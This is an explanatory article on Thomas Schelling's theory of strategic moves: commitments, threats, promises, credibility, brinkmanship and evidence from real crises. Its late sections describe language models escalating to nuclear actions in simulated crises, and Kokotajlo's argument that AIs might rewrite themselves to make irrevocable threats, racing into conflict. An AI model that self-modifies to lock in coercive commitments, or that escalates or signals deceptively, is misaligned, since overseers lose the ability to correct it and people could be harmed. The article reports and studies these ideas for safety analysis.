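# Schelling's strategic moves: commitments, threats, promises and warnings

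## What a strategic move is, and the kinds there are

A strategic move is an action one party takes to change what another does by changing what the other expects of it. Union leaders make one when, before wage talks, they persuade their own members that any negotiator who settles for less than two dollars an hour is incompetent. The leaders would then risk their own jobs by accepting less, so an employer who sees this has reason to offer more. The term and the example come from the American economist Thomas Schelling (1921–2016), whose *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) is the founding text. Strategic moves mostly work by self-binding, in which a party gives up some of its own freedom where the other side can see it. The main kinds are commitments, threats and promises. Warnings and assurances sound similar to threats and promises but do not bind the party that makes them.

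In his short 1993 memoir, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling traced the idea to graduate school, when he was reading reviews of the first big book on game theory but not the book itself. He then spent five years negotiating foreign aid and military matters for the Marshall Plan, the American programme for rebuilding Europe, and kept seeing the idea at work.

### What game theory had left out

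Game theory studies decisions whose outcome depends on what other people decide. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome, and a payoff table lists the payoffs for every combination of choices. Lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, the university's free archive of course material, contain a simple case. A used car cost the dealer $17,000 and is worth $21,000 to the buyer. The dealer says he will take no less than $20,000; the buyer says he will pay no more than $18,000. Each can give in or hold out, and if both give in they meet at $19,000. In thousands of dollars, with the buyer's gain first:

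| | Dealer gives in | Dealer holds out |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer gives in** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Buyer holds out** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

The table does not settle who gets the better price if the two choose at the same moment, but the order of moves settles it if they choose in turn. When the buyer goes first and holds out, the dealer can have 1 by giving in or 0 by holding out, so he gives in and the buyer gains 3. The buyer would do equally well with fewer options. If he had visibly lost the ability to give in, the top row of the table would be gone, and the dealer would face the same choice between 1 and 0.

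Nothing like this can happen in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Players in such a game want to be unpredictable. The economists Avinash Dixit and Barry Nalebuff give the example of tennis in their game theory entry for Econlib, an online economics library. An opponent will exploit any pattern in a player's passing shots, so the player has to mix them. With full information, moving first is never an advantage in a zero-sum game, and losing an option never helps.

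Schelling studied the much larger class of games that mix conflict with common interest. He included nearly all bargaining, and any war short of a war of extermination, because both sides would rather avoid some of the possible outcomes. In these games, a player who has really committed himself to a strategy often wants the other side to learn what it is.

Schelling thought the game theorists of the 1950s had defined strategic moves away. John von Neumann, the mathematician who founded the field, had shown how to rewrite any game with successive moves as a single table in which each player chooses one complete plan. When Schelling did this for a small game, with two choices for each player and an option for one of them to commit himself first, the table had twelve rows and eight columns. It still gave the right answer, but it left out the timing, the lines of communication and the means of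 enforcement, which determine who can commit himself.

In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, the game theorist Roger Myerson (2009) credits the book with redirecting the field. John Nash had defined his equilibrium, a set of strategies each of which is the best reply to the others, by 1951, but for a decade most theorists went on studying models that described only what each group of players could jointly guarantee itself. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten then extended Nash's approach to games with hidden information and successive moves. Myerson traces this work to Schelling's influence. In 1961 Harsanyi promised, in a footnote replying to Schelling's criticism, to extend his theory in this direction. Selten acknowledged in 1964 that Schelling had raised important questions about how people commit themselves, and their joint book of 1988 credits him with first pointing out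 how much the ability to commit matters. Myerson was writing for a conference in Schelling's honour, but the documentary evidence he cites is fairly strong. Schelling himself was less satisfied, writing in his 1980 preface that he had hoped to turn game theory towards practical problems but that most game theorists had stayed with the mathematics.

### Lowering one's own payoffs

Schelling defined a strategic move as one that influences another person's choice in the mover's favour "by affecting the other person's expectations on how one's self will behave". The mover constrains the other person by constraining himself. Schelling also described commitments, threats and promises in terms of the payoff table, where the mover in effect lowers some of his own payoffs, visibly and irreversibly. Daniel Ellsberg, a fellow strategist, independently arrived at the same formulation.

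The two versions fit together because a penalty on every course except one makes that one the mover's best choice. The other party can then predict what he will do from his altered payoffs, without having to trust his word.

In Schelling's example, a man is buying a house that is worth $20,000 to him. He wants the seller to believe that he will not pay more than $16,000, but saying so doesn't prove it. If he wants the house because it is near his work, he could make it true by moving his business, but then he would lose the value he hoped to keep. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house.

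| Price | Buyer's gain without the bet | Buyer's gain with the bet |
|---|---|---|
| $16,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| $17,000 | $3,000 | −$2,000 |
| $19,000 | $1,000 | −$4,000 |
| No sale | 0 | 0 |

Before the bet, the buyer would have paid $19,000 rather than lose the house, and a seller who knew this could hold out. After the bet, any price above $16,000 costs him more than $21,000 in all for a house worth $20,000, so he would walk away, and the seller can see this. If the seller prefers $16,000 to keeping the house, he sells, unless he refuses out of spite.

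If the buyer bet only $1,000, he would still gain by paying anything up to $19,000, so the seller could push him that far. The forfeit has to be at least $4,000 to close the whole gap. The seller must also know about the bet, and it must be hard to undo. Schelling noted that a seller who can reach the third party may offer him a small sum to release the buyer. The bet also fails if the seller has committed himself to $19,000 first.

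A commitment in the narrow sense binds a party to one course of action whatever the other party does. Schelling regarded it as equivalent to moving first. A threat or a promise instead fixes how a party will respond, so it is useful only when the other party has to act first.

### A threat and a promise in one table

Schelling defines a threat as an assertion that one will respond to another party's unwanted act in a way one would plainly prefer not to once the act had occurred. A promise raises the same problem, because once the other party has done as asked, the promiser would gain by going back on his word. One of Schelling's tables contains both problems. He called the players Row and Column and didn't describe their situation, but the numbers fit well with the case he mentions next, that of flushing out spies. In that case, Column is the spy, who moves first and either stays hidden (I)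 or comes forward (II). Row is the government, which responds leniently (i) or harshly (ii). Row's payoff is listed first.

| | Column: I (stay hidden) | Column: II (come forward) |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: i (lenient)** | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| **Row: ii (harsh)** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |

If Column stays hidden, Row would rather be lenient (2) than pay for a relentless pursuit (1). If she comes forward, Row would rather punish her (5) than let her off (4). Column can work this out before she moves. Hiding brings her 5 and coming forward brings her 0, so she hides, and Row gets 2. Binding himself changes Row's prospects as follows:

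| What Row has bound himself to | If Column picks I | If Column picks II | Column's choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2, 5 | 5, 0 | I | 2, 5 |
| The threat: ii if she picks I | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | I | 1, 1 |
| The promise: i if she picks II | 2, 5 | 4, 4 | I | 2, 5 |
| Both | 1, 1 | 4, 4 | II | 4, 4 |

The threat alone makes hiding bad for Column, but coming forward is still worse, so she hides and Row must carry out a pursuit he did not want. He ends up with less than if he had kept quiet. The promise alone makes coming forward worth 4 to her, but hiding is still worth 5, so she hides. She comes forward only if Row makes both the threat and the promise. An unconditional commitment would not help Row either, because committing to harshness gives the same outcomes as the threat alone, and committing to leniency gives the same outcomes as the promise alone.

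To make the threat binding, Row attaches a penalty p to being lenient after I. He will then be harsh only if 2 − p is less than 1, so p must be above 1. To make the promise binding, he attaches a penalty p to being harsh after II. He will then be lenient only if 5 − p is less than 4, so p must again be above 1. If both penalties are 2, Row's payoff for lenience towards a hidden spy falls from 2 to 0, and his payoff for punishing one who came forward falls from 5 to 3. Two of his four possible payoffs are now worse and none is better, yet the payoff he actually receives rises from 2 to 4, and he never incurs either penalty.

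Column gets 4 here, but would have got 5 if Row had been unable to promise. This result conflicts with the obvious definition of a promise as a commitment the other party welcomes. Schelling considered defining it instead as a commitment that the other party can choose to enforce or release. That definition fits contracts. A company benefits from being liable to lawsuits, for example, because nobody would lend to a borrower who could not be sued. But the definition fails when the promiser binds himself by an irreversible act, because nobody can then release him. Schelling concluded that threat and promise are best treated as names for two aspects of one tactic, conditional self-commitment.

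### Warnings and assurances

People also use "threat" for a statement of what they would want to do anyway. Schelling did so himself early in the book, where a man who says he will fight if attacked is making a threat. In a later footnote, he proposed calling such statements "warnings". A property owner who tells a trespasser he will call the police is giving a warning, because he would have every reason to call them, whereas saying he will shoot is a threat, because he would presumably rather not.

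A warning can only inform, and it binds nobody. It is useful only if the trespasser doesn't already know what the owner will do, in which case it spares them both an outcome neither wants.

The same footnote adds that a party often binds itself first and announces it afterwards. Because the binding changes its incentives, the party would then carry out the punishment willingly, so the announcement is in effect a warning. Once Row has attached his penalties, he is telling Column the truth about what he will prefer, but like anyone who gives a warning, he still has to get her to believe it.

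An assurance, the positive counterpart of a warning, is a statement that one will respond favourably because one will want to. The slides on MIT OpenCourseWare use a family dinner to distinguish it from a promise. A child decides whether to eat the vegetables, and a parent then decides about dessert.

| | Child's payoff | Parent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetables, then dessert | 3 | 4 |
| Vegetables, no dessert | 1 | 3 |
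| No vegetables, dessert anyway | 4 | 2 |
| Neither | 2 | 1 |

Without a strategic move, the child refuses the vegetables and the parent serves dessert anyway, because the parent gets 2 from serving it and 1 from withholding it. "No dessert unless you eat your vegetables" combines a threat with an assurance. Withholding dessert is a threat because the parent would rather not do it. Serving dessert after the child has eaten the vegetables is an assurance because the parent prefers to do it (4 against 3) and doesn't need to be bound to it. The child now gets 3 from eating the vegetables and 2 from refusing, and so eats them. A threat can therefore work without a promise when the threatener would want to reward compliance anyway. This was not true of Row, who would have liked to punish the spy.

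Textbooks usually follow the classification in Dixit and Nalebuff's *Thinking Strategically* (1991), which Collins also presents in *Strategic moves and commitment*. Unconditional strategic moves are commitments, and conditional ones are threats or promises. Dixit and Nalebuff do not count warnings and assurances as strategic moves because, in their view, these change nobody's incentives.

This classification is tidier than Schelling's. He would count a warning as a move if it told the other party something new. His moves also include cutting a line of communication, as when a wife says on the telephone where she is going to dine and hangs up, and handing a decision to an agent. Dixit and Nalebuff treat both as ways of making a commitment believable. They also separate threats from promises more firmly than he did. Their scheme is easier to apply to a given statement because it depends only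 on whether the speaker would want to do the thing anyway when the time came.

### Deterrence and compellence

In a later book, *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling also distinguished moves by their purpose. Deterrence is getting someone not to act, while compellence, a word he coined, is getting someone to act or to stop. Athenarium's *Commitments, threats, and promises* repeats his comparison of deterrence to a trip-wire, which one party sets up before leaving the next step to the other. Compellence typically requires the first party to act and keep acting until the other complies.

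Threats and promises can each serve either purpose. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev illustrates this with North Korea's nuclear programme in his lecture notes. The combinations look roughly like this:

| | To deter North Korea from pursuing a programme | To compel it to give one up |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat** | Punish it if it goes ahead | Cut off aid, or strike power plants, unless it dismantles |
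| **Promise** | Reward it for as long as it abstains | Invest and build other plants once it dismantles |

Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, argues that in practice threats suit deterrence and promises suit compellence. A deterrent threat can stand for decades without further action, whereas a deterrent promise means rewarding the other state year after year, which may strengthen the state one fears. A compellent threat needs a deadline, or the other party can stall. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, said he was ready to wait for a Soviet answer until hell froze over. Slantchev calls this bad strategy because the Soviet Union could have used the time to make its missiles operational. A compellent promise gives the other side a reason to comply quickly and prove that it has.

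Deterrent threats are vulnerable to what Slantchev calls salami tactics, in which the opponent advances in steps too small to trigger the response. He bases his rule of thumb on reasoning and Cold War cases, without counting successes and failures. As an exception, he allows that a state might deter a dissatisfied power by making peace so comfortable for it that it would lose too much by going to war.

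### What success costs, and why the two come in pairs

Schelling observed that a promise is a burden to its maker when it succeeds, and a threat when it fails, because that is when each has to be carried out. In the spy table, Row gets 4 by keeping his word after a successful promise, one less than the 5 he could have had by punishing Column. He loses nothing from the threatened pursuit because it never takes place.

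Someone who promises more than necessary loses the excess when he keeps his promise. Someone who threatens more than necessary may lose nothing if the other party believes the threat and complies, because he never has to carry it out. But Schelling noted that a threatener may have misread his opponent, or his message may not arrive, and he is then committed to a punishment that hurts him as well. The greater that risk, the more reason he has to choose the smallest threat that will work.

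A threat influences a choice only if complying leads to a better outcome than defying. The party making the threat often controls both outcomes, so a government may need to make promises as well, even if it finds them more burdensome than threats. Schelling argued that a threat of massive nuclear destruction deters an enemy only alongside an implied promise not to destroy him if he holds back. An enemy who expects an attack either way may as well strike first. Myerson makes restraint part of the definition of a deterrent strategy, which must threaten those who attack and offer better treatment to those who do not. Carrying out the threat or keeping the promise may run against the nation's short-run interest, so either may require a binding commitment.

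One of Schelling's small models has the same structure. A single gunman with six bullets is holding up twenty men. They can overpower him if they accept six deaths, or beat him without losing anyone if they visibly commit themselves to rushing him unless he surrenders. But he is unlikely to surrender if he expects them to kill him once they have his gun, so they must also commit themselves to letting him live.

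## What makes a threat or promise believable

When you make a threat or promise, you would rather not follow through once the threat has failed or the other side has done its part of the bargain, and the other side can see this from the start. Your credibility, the degree to which the other side believes you will do what you said, therefore depends less on how firmly you speak than on what you will want, or be able, to do when the time comes.

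Reinhard Selten turned this into a formal test, called subgame perfection, in 1965. A subgame is what remains of a game from some point onwards. A set of plans passes the test if every player would still want to follow his plan in every subgame, including those nobody expects to reach.

The family dinner shows why Nash's equilibrium is not enough to make a threat believable. Suppose the parent plans to withhold dessert unless the child eats the vegetables, and the child eats them. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither can gain by changing plans alone. The child's payoff would fall from 3 to 2, and the parent already has the best possible payoff, 4. But the equilibrium depends on a threat the parent never has to carry out. If the child refused, the parent would rather serve dessert. The threat is therefore not believable, and a child who reasons backwards from the parent's last choice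 will refuse.

To make the threat believable, the parent has to change the game. Dixit and Nalebuff list eight devices for doing this, and *Credibility* (Rasmusen, 2002), a course page based on their book, gives everyday examples. Some devices change which option a party will prefer at the final choice, and others remove that choice.

### Changing the payoffs: reputation and contracts

Reputation makes backing down less attractive, because giving in now leads to losses later. A government that pays one group of hijackers can expect more hijackings. A tax amnesty brings in money now, but taxpayers who expect another have less reason to pay on time.

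Schelling pointed out that this device favours whoever has more dealings to protect. A union that bargains with many employers can argue that conceding to one would weaken its position with the others, but an employer with one plant and one union cannot. The device also depends on publicity, because a secret settlement would not embarrass the side that conceded. The employer can make it easier for the union to concede by moving part of the settlement into fringe benefits, so that outsiders cannot compare the result with the original wage demand.

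A contract can make a threat or promise more believable by adding a legal penalty for breaking it, as the house buyer's bet did. The weakness, according to Schelling, is that the penalty is paid to someone else, who can join the bargaining and agree to waive it. Betting with many people helps, because the seller would have to find and persuade all of them. A counterparty whose business depends on never renegotiating would be better still.

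A threat must also clearly define the act that will trigger the penalty. After a threat has failed, both sides would like to avoid the punishment, so both will look for an interpretation of the threat that doesn't require it. If the target can see such a loophole from the start, the threat is weaker. Schelling's example is the Formosa Resolution of 1955, in which the US Congress authorised the defence of Taiwan but left it unclear whether this covered Quemoy, an island close to the Chinese mainland.

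Vague terms also make a threat or promise less believable. In 1950 the Economic Cooperation Administration, which ran the Marshall Plan, announced that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. It had not worked out what each country would otherwise have received, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had rewarded or punished anyone.

Sometimes nobody can observe whether a promise has been broken. Someone who buys a vote in a secret ballot cannot see how the voter used it, so he may have to pay whenever his candidate wins, although that depends mostly on other people. Employers accept the same compromise when they pay salespeople for sales rather than effort. Two countries that agree not to use an island for military purposes may have to make the island useless.

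### Other people and small steps

Teamwork leaves enforcement to a group. Someone who would break a rule alone may keep it if his colleagues would shun him otherwise. This fails when members would rather protect one another than punish, which is why some honour codes also penalise anyone who fails to report a cheat.

A mandated agent acts for you but is less free, or less willing, to give way than you are. A motorist might not bother to sue over a small accident, but his insurance company will, because it has a reputation to keep up for the next accident. In Slantchev's example, an American president tells the Soviet Union that he would gladly sign a generous agreement but that Congress would never ratify it. A leader used to dictatorship may not believe that a legislature can constrain a president. If the constraint is real, the talks may break down over a deal that both leaders wanted.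 Using an agent also fails if the other side knows that you can overrule the agent.

Carrying out an agreement in small steps reduces what either party can gain by cheating at any step. Suppose two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays second is better off keeping the money. If they divide the gifts into many small contributions, each can stop as soon as the other does, and neither risks more than one contribution. Homeowners pay building contractors in stages for the same reason.

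Threats can work this way too. A donor country is unlikely to cut off all aid over a small misuse of funds, but it can believably cut a little each time, and the first few cuts make the later ones more believable. This requires that both the offence and the punishment can be divided into small amounts. The last step is a weak point because no later step depends on it. If both parties know which step is last, they can expect cheating there, and cheating becomes more likely at the step before it too, so it helps to leave the end date open.

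### Removing options: silence and burned bridges

A party that cuts communication cannot be talked out of its position. A firm that hands unpaid bills to a collection agency, for example, no longer hears the debtors' pleas. But a party that cuts communication may also not hear about its own mistakes or learn that the other side has complied. Slantchev describes a Cold War arrangement under which American bombers headed for their targets in a crisis unless they were recalled, so a radio failure could have started a war after the crisis was over. Under the later fail-safe procedure, crews flew to holding points outside Soviet territory and turned back unless they received an explicit order to attack.

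Burning bridges removes the tempting option physically, as armies did when they destroyed their own line of retreat. Slantchev works out its value in a simple crisis between two states, with State 1's payoff first:

| | State 2 holds back | State 2 escalates |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 holds back** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **State 1 escalates** | 1, −1 | −5, −5 |

If neither state can see what the other is doing, he thinks the most reasonable prediction is that each escalates with probability 0.2. Escalating then has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2, the same as holding back, which brings 0.8 × 0 − 0.2 × 1 = −0.2. If State 2 visibly destroys its ability to hold back, State 1 must choose between −1 for holding back and −5 for escalating. It therefore holds back, and State 2 gets 1 instead of −0.2.

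Burning a bridge to cut off your own retreat works only if the other side sees it burn before acting and can still retreat itself. In the *Iliad*, the Trojans keep trying to burn the Greeks' ships, which Slantchev considers a mistake because without ships the Greeks would have had to stay and fight.

Even a visible commitment may not deter a rival. The slides on MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of Polaroid, which stayed entirely in instant photography and so had to fight any company that entered the market. Kodak entered anyway in 1976. Polaroid fought, and in 1990 a court awarded it about $900 million. Kodak had to withdraw, but only after a long and expensive contest that the commitment should have prevented.

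### The threat that leaves something to chance

Some punishments would be so terrible for both sides that hardly anyone would believe a threat to carry them out. For example, a state will struggle to persuade another that it would start a nuclear war over a minor piece of territory. Schelling's solution was to threaten a risk of disaster rather than the disaster itself.

In his model, the target gains 1 if it defies the threat and escapes punishment, loses 10 if it is punished, and gets 0 if it complies. If the risk of punishment is *r*, the expected value of defying is (1 − *r*) × 1 − *r* × 10, or 1 − 11*r*. This is negative when *r* is above 1/11, so a risk of just over 9% is enough to deter. If the target loses *X* when punished, the threshold is 1/(1 + *X*).

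A certain punishment would deter too, but a threat of any size can fail through a misjudgement or a lost message. Suppose there is a 20% chance of this, and that the threatener gains 1 from compliance, gets 0 from unpunished defiance and loses 10 if the punishment happens. Making no threat is worth 0 to him. Schelling's formula then gives these results:

| Risk of punishment after defiance | Value of defiance to the target | Value of the threat to the threatener |
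|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.45 | −0.5 |
| 10% | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| 40% | −3.4 | 0 |
| 100% | −10 | −1.2 |

The 5% threat deters nobody and still exposes the threatener to the risk. A threat of certain punishment deters every target that can be deterred, but carrying it out against the rest hurts him so much that he would do better to make no threat. His best choice is a risk just above the threshold for deterrence.

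When a threat works by creating a risk, that risk has to lie partly outside the threatener's control. If he says he will decide later whether to punish, the target will expect him not to. Schelling thought that international crises create enough uncertainty by themselves, through false alarms, misunderstandings and governments that cannot fully predict their own decisions. He defined brinkmanship as deliberately creating a recognisable risk of war that one does not completely control. He compared the brink to a curved slope that gets steeper further down, where a climber may slip despite his best efforts and drag down the adversary roped to him. On this view, even a small force that could not win a limited war may deter an attack, because any fighting makes a much larger war more likely.

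Often the threatener has to start running the risk before the target can comply. If a hitchhiker pulls a gun, the driver can speed up dangerously until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The speed has to be frightening, but the car has to be able to survive it long enough for the hitchhiker to comply. If the car were perfectly safe below sixty and certain to crash at sixty, no speed would meet both conditions.

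Brinkmanship can fail because the disaster happens, or because the target holds out in the hope that the other side will lose its nerve first. A bluff loses its force once someone calls it, but brinkmanship can keep its force after a target defies it. Like a survivor of Russian roulette, a target that defies a real risk and escapes has learned little about its chances next time.

### How a target can defend itself

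The target's best defence is to act before anyone makes the threat, because the threat then has nothing left to deter. If it cannot act yet, it can visibly commit itself to acting. It can also make itself unreachable. Schelling suggested that a law confining a kidnapping victim's friends and relatives would discourage kidnappers by leaving them nobody to send a ransom demand to, though he admitted that this was perhaps impractical.

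Handing the decision to someone or something else can also make a commitment believable. A time lock on a bank vault protects the staff, because a robber gains nothing by threatening people who cannot open it. University rules against changing recorded grades protect instructors from pressure by students in the same way. The secret ballot prevents voters from proving how they voted, so someone who threatens them cannot tell whether they complied.

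All of these must be in place and known before the threatener commits himself. A target that becomes deaf or stubborn afterwards only makes the punishment more likely. The threatener may also be able to counter them. In May 1957, striking Japanese railway workers halted 192 trains by sitting on the tracks. Schelling proposed that the driver set the train moving slowly, climb down where everyone could see him and leave the strikers to get out of the way. The strikers could forestall this by locking themselves to the rails and throwing away the key, provided they told the driver before he got off.

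### The objection from irrationality

Much of this seems to assume that people calculate coolly and have consistent aims, which may not be true of leaders in a crisis. Schelling accepted that the assumption might produce a caricature, but defended it as a productive starting point and a benchmark for comparing actual behaviour. He also argued that irrationality can mean different things, including confused values, faulty calculation, poor communication or a group whose members want different things. A theorist can build several of these into a model. The risk of losing control in brinkmanship is an example.

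Schelling also argued that rationality can be a disadvantage. A person who seems not to care about injury, or not to understand a threat, is hard to coerce. Schelling had heard secondhand that patients in mental hospitals sometimes cultivate such attitudes to get their way. His theory explains why this works and why a rational person might want to become less rational.

The reply supports the general method better than it supports any particular number. A risk of one in eleven deters only a target that values the outcomes and weighs the risk as the formula assumes, and the threatener can rarely be sure of that. Schelling left the question of how well the theory describes behaviour to later judgement.

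### Evidence from real and simulated crises

The most direct evidence on compellent threats comes from Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*. He collected 210 episodes in which one state explicitly demanded that another change the status quo in some material way, and threatened force if it refused. He left out threats made during wars and threats against groups other than states. The target complied in full in 87 cases, or 41.4%. Success varied with the challenger's position and behaviour:

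| Challenger | Success rate if yes | Success rate if no |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilised troops or otherwise displayed force | 50.0% (81 of 162) | 12.5% (6 of 48) |
| Spent more on its military than the target | 36.2% (59 of 163) | 59.6% (28 of 47) |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target had none | 18.2% (6 of 33) | 45.8% (81 of 177) |
| Was a democracy | 40.0% (26 of 65) | 42.1% (61 of 145) |

The first row fits the theory, since moving troops costs money, unlike a verbal threat alone. But these are simple comparisons, and governments that intend to carry out their threats are probably more likely to mobilise. The last row counts against a popular extension of the theory, that democratic leaders make more believable threats because voters punish them for backing down.

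Strong states have a poor record of getting their way through threats, even though they can threaten the most harm. Sechser suggests that giving in to a powerful challenger may invite further demands, so the target has more reason to resist. If he is right, these challengers lack a believable promise to stop. Strong states may also fail because they demand more.

Later work also finds that nuclear weapons are of limited use for compellence. *Standoffs*, a book chapter that also examines more than 200 compellent threats, finds that nuclear states succeed no more often than others. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, put the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30%. These figures don't measure deterrence, where a successful threat may leave no visible event to count. Lebow and Stein (1990) criticised two prominent deterrence studies on this ground, arguing that researchers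 find it very hard to identify successes and to infer what a would-be challenger intended.

Scholars also dispute whether a reputation for resolve helps a state. Daryl Press, in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), studied how leaders assessed their opponents during the crises before the Second World War and those over Berlin and Cuba. He found that they looked at the opponent's current power and interests and paid little attention to its past conduct. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly let his deadlines over Berlin pass, yet Western governments still took his threats seriously.

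Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo replied in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) with a statistical study of disputes between states. They found that countries that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges, and argued that studies of crises miss much of this effect because a state with a strong reputation may never be challenged. The two findings are compatible if reputation matters more to whether a crisis begins than to how leaders judge each other during it.

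Language models provide a new kind of test. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both models announced an intention and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action did not have to match the announcement. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions, which ranged from alerts to strikes. The models could also concede in eight ways, from a minimal concession to complete surrender, but never did.

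Being believed does not protect a player if others believe it will hold back. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 announced restraint and showed it. Its opponents believed it and escalated, and it lost all four of its games against the other models. Under a deadline it became far more aggressive and won six of eight games, in some cases against opponents that still expected restraint.

Payne also concludes that high mutual credibility sped up escalation, but his evidence is thin. It comes mainly from one game in which Claude played itself, which turned nuclear on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. GPT-5.2 had equally high credibility against itself and played for 40 turns, while Gemini, with low credibility on both sides, went nuclear on turn 1. The set-up may also have encouraged escalation, because the instructions described one leader as risk-tolerant and every game ended with a winner.

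## When both sides can commit: the commitment races problem

In most of the cases so far, only one party binds itself. Schelling also imagined a society in which anyone can do so by saying "cross my heart", words that everyone treats as absolutely binding. If the house buyer says "$16,000, cross my heart", the seller can only take the offer or lose the sale. If the seller first says "$19,000, cross my heart", the buyer must pay that or lose the house. Whoever makes the first firm offer wins, as long as each knows the other's limit.

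Now suppose they bargain by letter. An offer binds its writer when he signs it, but the other party learns of it only when the letter arrives. Both may sign before either letter arrives, and then there is no sale, even though each would have preferred the other's price to no deal.

Schelling noted that when communication is slow, a party who is known to be out of reach has an advantage. No message can stop him from committing himself, so the other party has to hold back. A party can gain the same advantage by not understanding the ceremonies the other side uses to commit itself, provided the other side knows he doesn't understand them.

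### What a race costs

A commitment race is a situation in which each party gains by binding itself before it learns what the other has bound itself to. A made-up example shows what this can cost. Two parties are dividing 100, and each decides whether to commit itself to a demand for 80 without seeing what the other does:

| | Other party holds back | Other party commits |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 50, 50 | 20, 80 |
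| **You commit** | 80, 20 | 0, 0 |

Each party does best to commit if it expects the other to hold back, and to hold back and take 20 if it expects the other to commit. This gives two stable outcomes in which exactly one party commits, but two equal parties have no basis for deciding which of them it should be.

If the parties cannot coordinate, the remaining equilibrium is for each to commit with the probability *p* that gives both choices the same expected payoff. This requires 80(1 − *p*) = 20*p* + 50(1 − *p*), so *p* is 0.6. Each party then expects 32, compared with 50 if neither could commit. Both commit 36% of the time, in which case neither gets anything.

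Clashes are less likely when they would do more damage. If each party lost 100 in a clash, the probability of committing would fall to 0.2 and clashes would happen 4% of the time. Each party's expected payoff would be 44, so both would still be better off without commitments.

Economists have modeled this problem. In Vincent Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982), bargainers don't know in advance how much they will lose by backing down, and both may rationally try to commit and end in deadlock. Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen's *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (2008) finds that if bargainers lose little by trying to commit but their attempts sometimes fail, both sides will try, and conflict follows whenever both succeed.

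Unreliable commitments don't remove the problem. Suppose each attempt to commit in the example above works half the time. If the other party doesn't try, trying is worth 65 and not trying is worth 50. If the other party does try, trying is worth 37.5 and not trying is worth 35. Trying is better in both cases, so both parties should try, and they clash a quarter of the time.

### Kokotajlo's argument

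The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo named the problem in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), a post on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. He considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and give no weight to how a situation came about. He calls them consequentialists, in a narrower sense than philosophers usually intend.

He calls such agents bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. He also calls them cowards because they give in to a believable threat whenever resisting would be worse for them, even if the threatener created the danger on purpose. Concern for reputation usually restrains both tendencies, but it may not when the stakes are high enough. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and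 the one who swerves loses, so the first to throw out the steering wheel wins.

Committing "first" here means binding oneself before learning of the other's commitment. If one agent binds itself on Monday and the other does so on Tuesday without having heard, the earlier date is no advantage. Neither can back down, and if their demands are incompatible, both suffer. Learning about a rival can therefore put an agent at a disadvantage. It may discover a commitment and will then give in to it, when it would have done better to commit before looking. So each agent has a reason to bind itself early, when it knows little about the world or the other agents, and a hasty commitment may turn out to be terrible.

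Kokotajlo thinks this pressure is especially strong for AIs that can rewrite themselves to be updateless. An updateless agent follows the plan that looked best before it received its latest information, even when that information makes another action look better. For example, before anyone has threatened you, the best plan may be never to give in, since this discourages threats. An ordinary agent may drop that plan once a threat arrives and giving in looks better, but an updateless agent sticks to it. Becoming updateless therefore means making many commitments at once, and the agent has to decide how long to think before doing so.

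He gives an example in which two AIs each modify themselves to punish bullies heavily. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they are locked into war.

Both standards are respectable. Nash's solution maximises the product of the parties' gains, while Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain. Suppose the AIs are dividing 100 units of computing power, and B can use no more than 50. Nash's solution gives them 50 each. Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives A about 67 and B about 33, which is two-thirds of what each could have used. If A insists on 67 and B on 50, their demands total 117 units, and each sees the other as the aggressor.

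Kokotajlo answers three objections:

- **Surely they would see the disaster coming.** They would have reasons to think longer, he replies, but also a reason to commit sooner, and the second pushes them to act before they are wise enough.
- **Brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, so why expect them among AIs?** People can't summon a lifelong commitment at will, whereas an AI might only have to alter its code. Some AIs may also be harder to retaliate against, or care less about their reputation. And people do fight, especially where no authority restrains them.
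- **An AI that fell for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for other silly arguments and be too foolish to do harm.** He hopes so, but would not count on it.

Kokotajlo describes a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets, and asks what would have happened if she had been able to bind herself to the threat. He argues that the stakes justify much more thought, though he does not claim that disaster is the likely outcome or that he is certain the problem is a big one. His argument depends on powerful AIs reasoning in this narrow way and finding it easy to bind themselves.

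### Would sensible agents race at all?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, rejects the first premise. He thinks commitment races happen only among agents that behave foolishly when they meet someone who seems committed. His example is the ultimatum game, in which two people get nothing unless they agree on how to divide $10. If someone demands $6 and he considers $5 fair, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demander can then expect slightly less than $5 and has gained nothing by being greedy. Applied to larger demands, the rule gives:

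| Demand | Agree with probability just under | Demander expects just under | Responder expects about |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83% | $5 | $3.33 |
| $8 | 63% | $5 | $1.25 |
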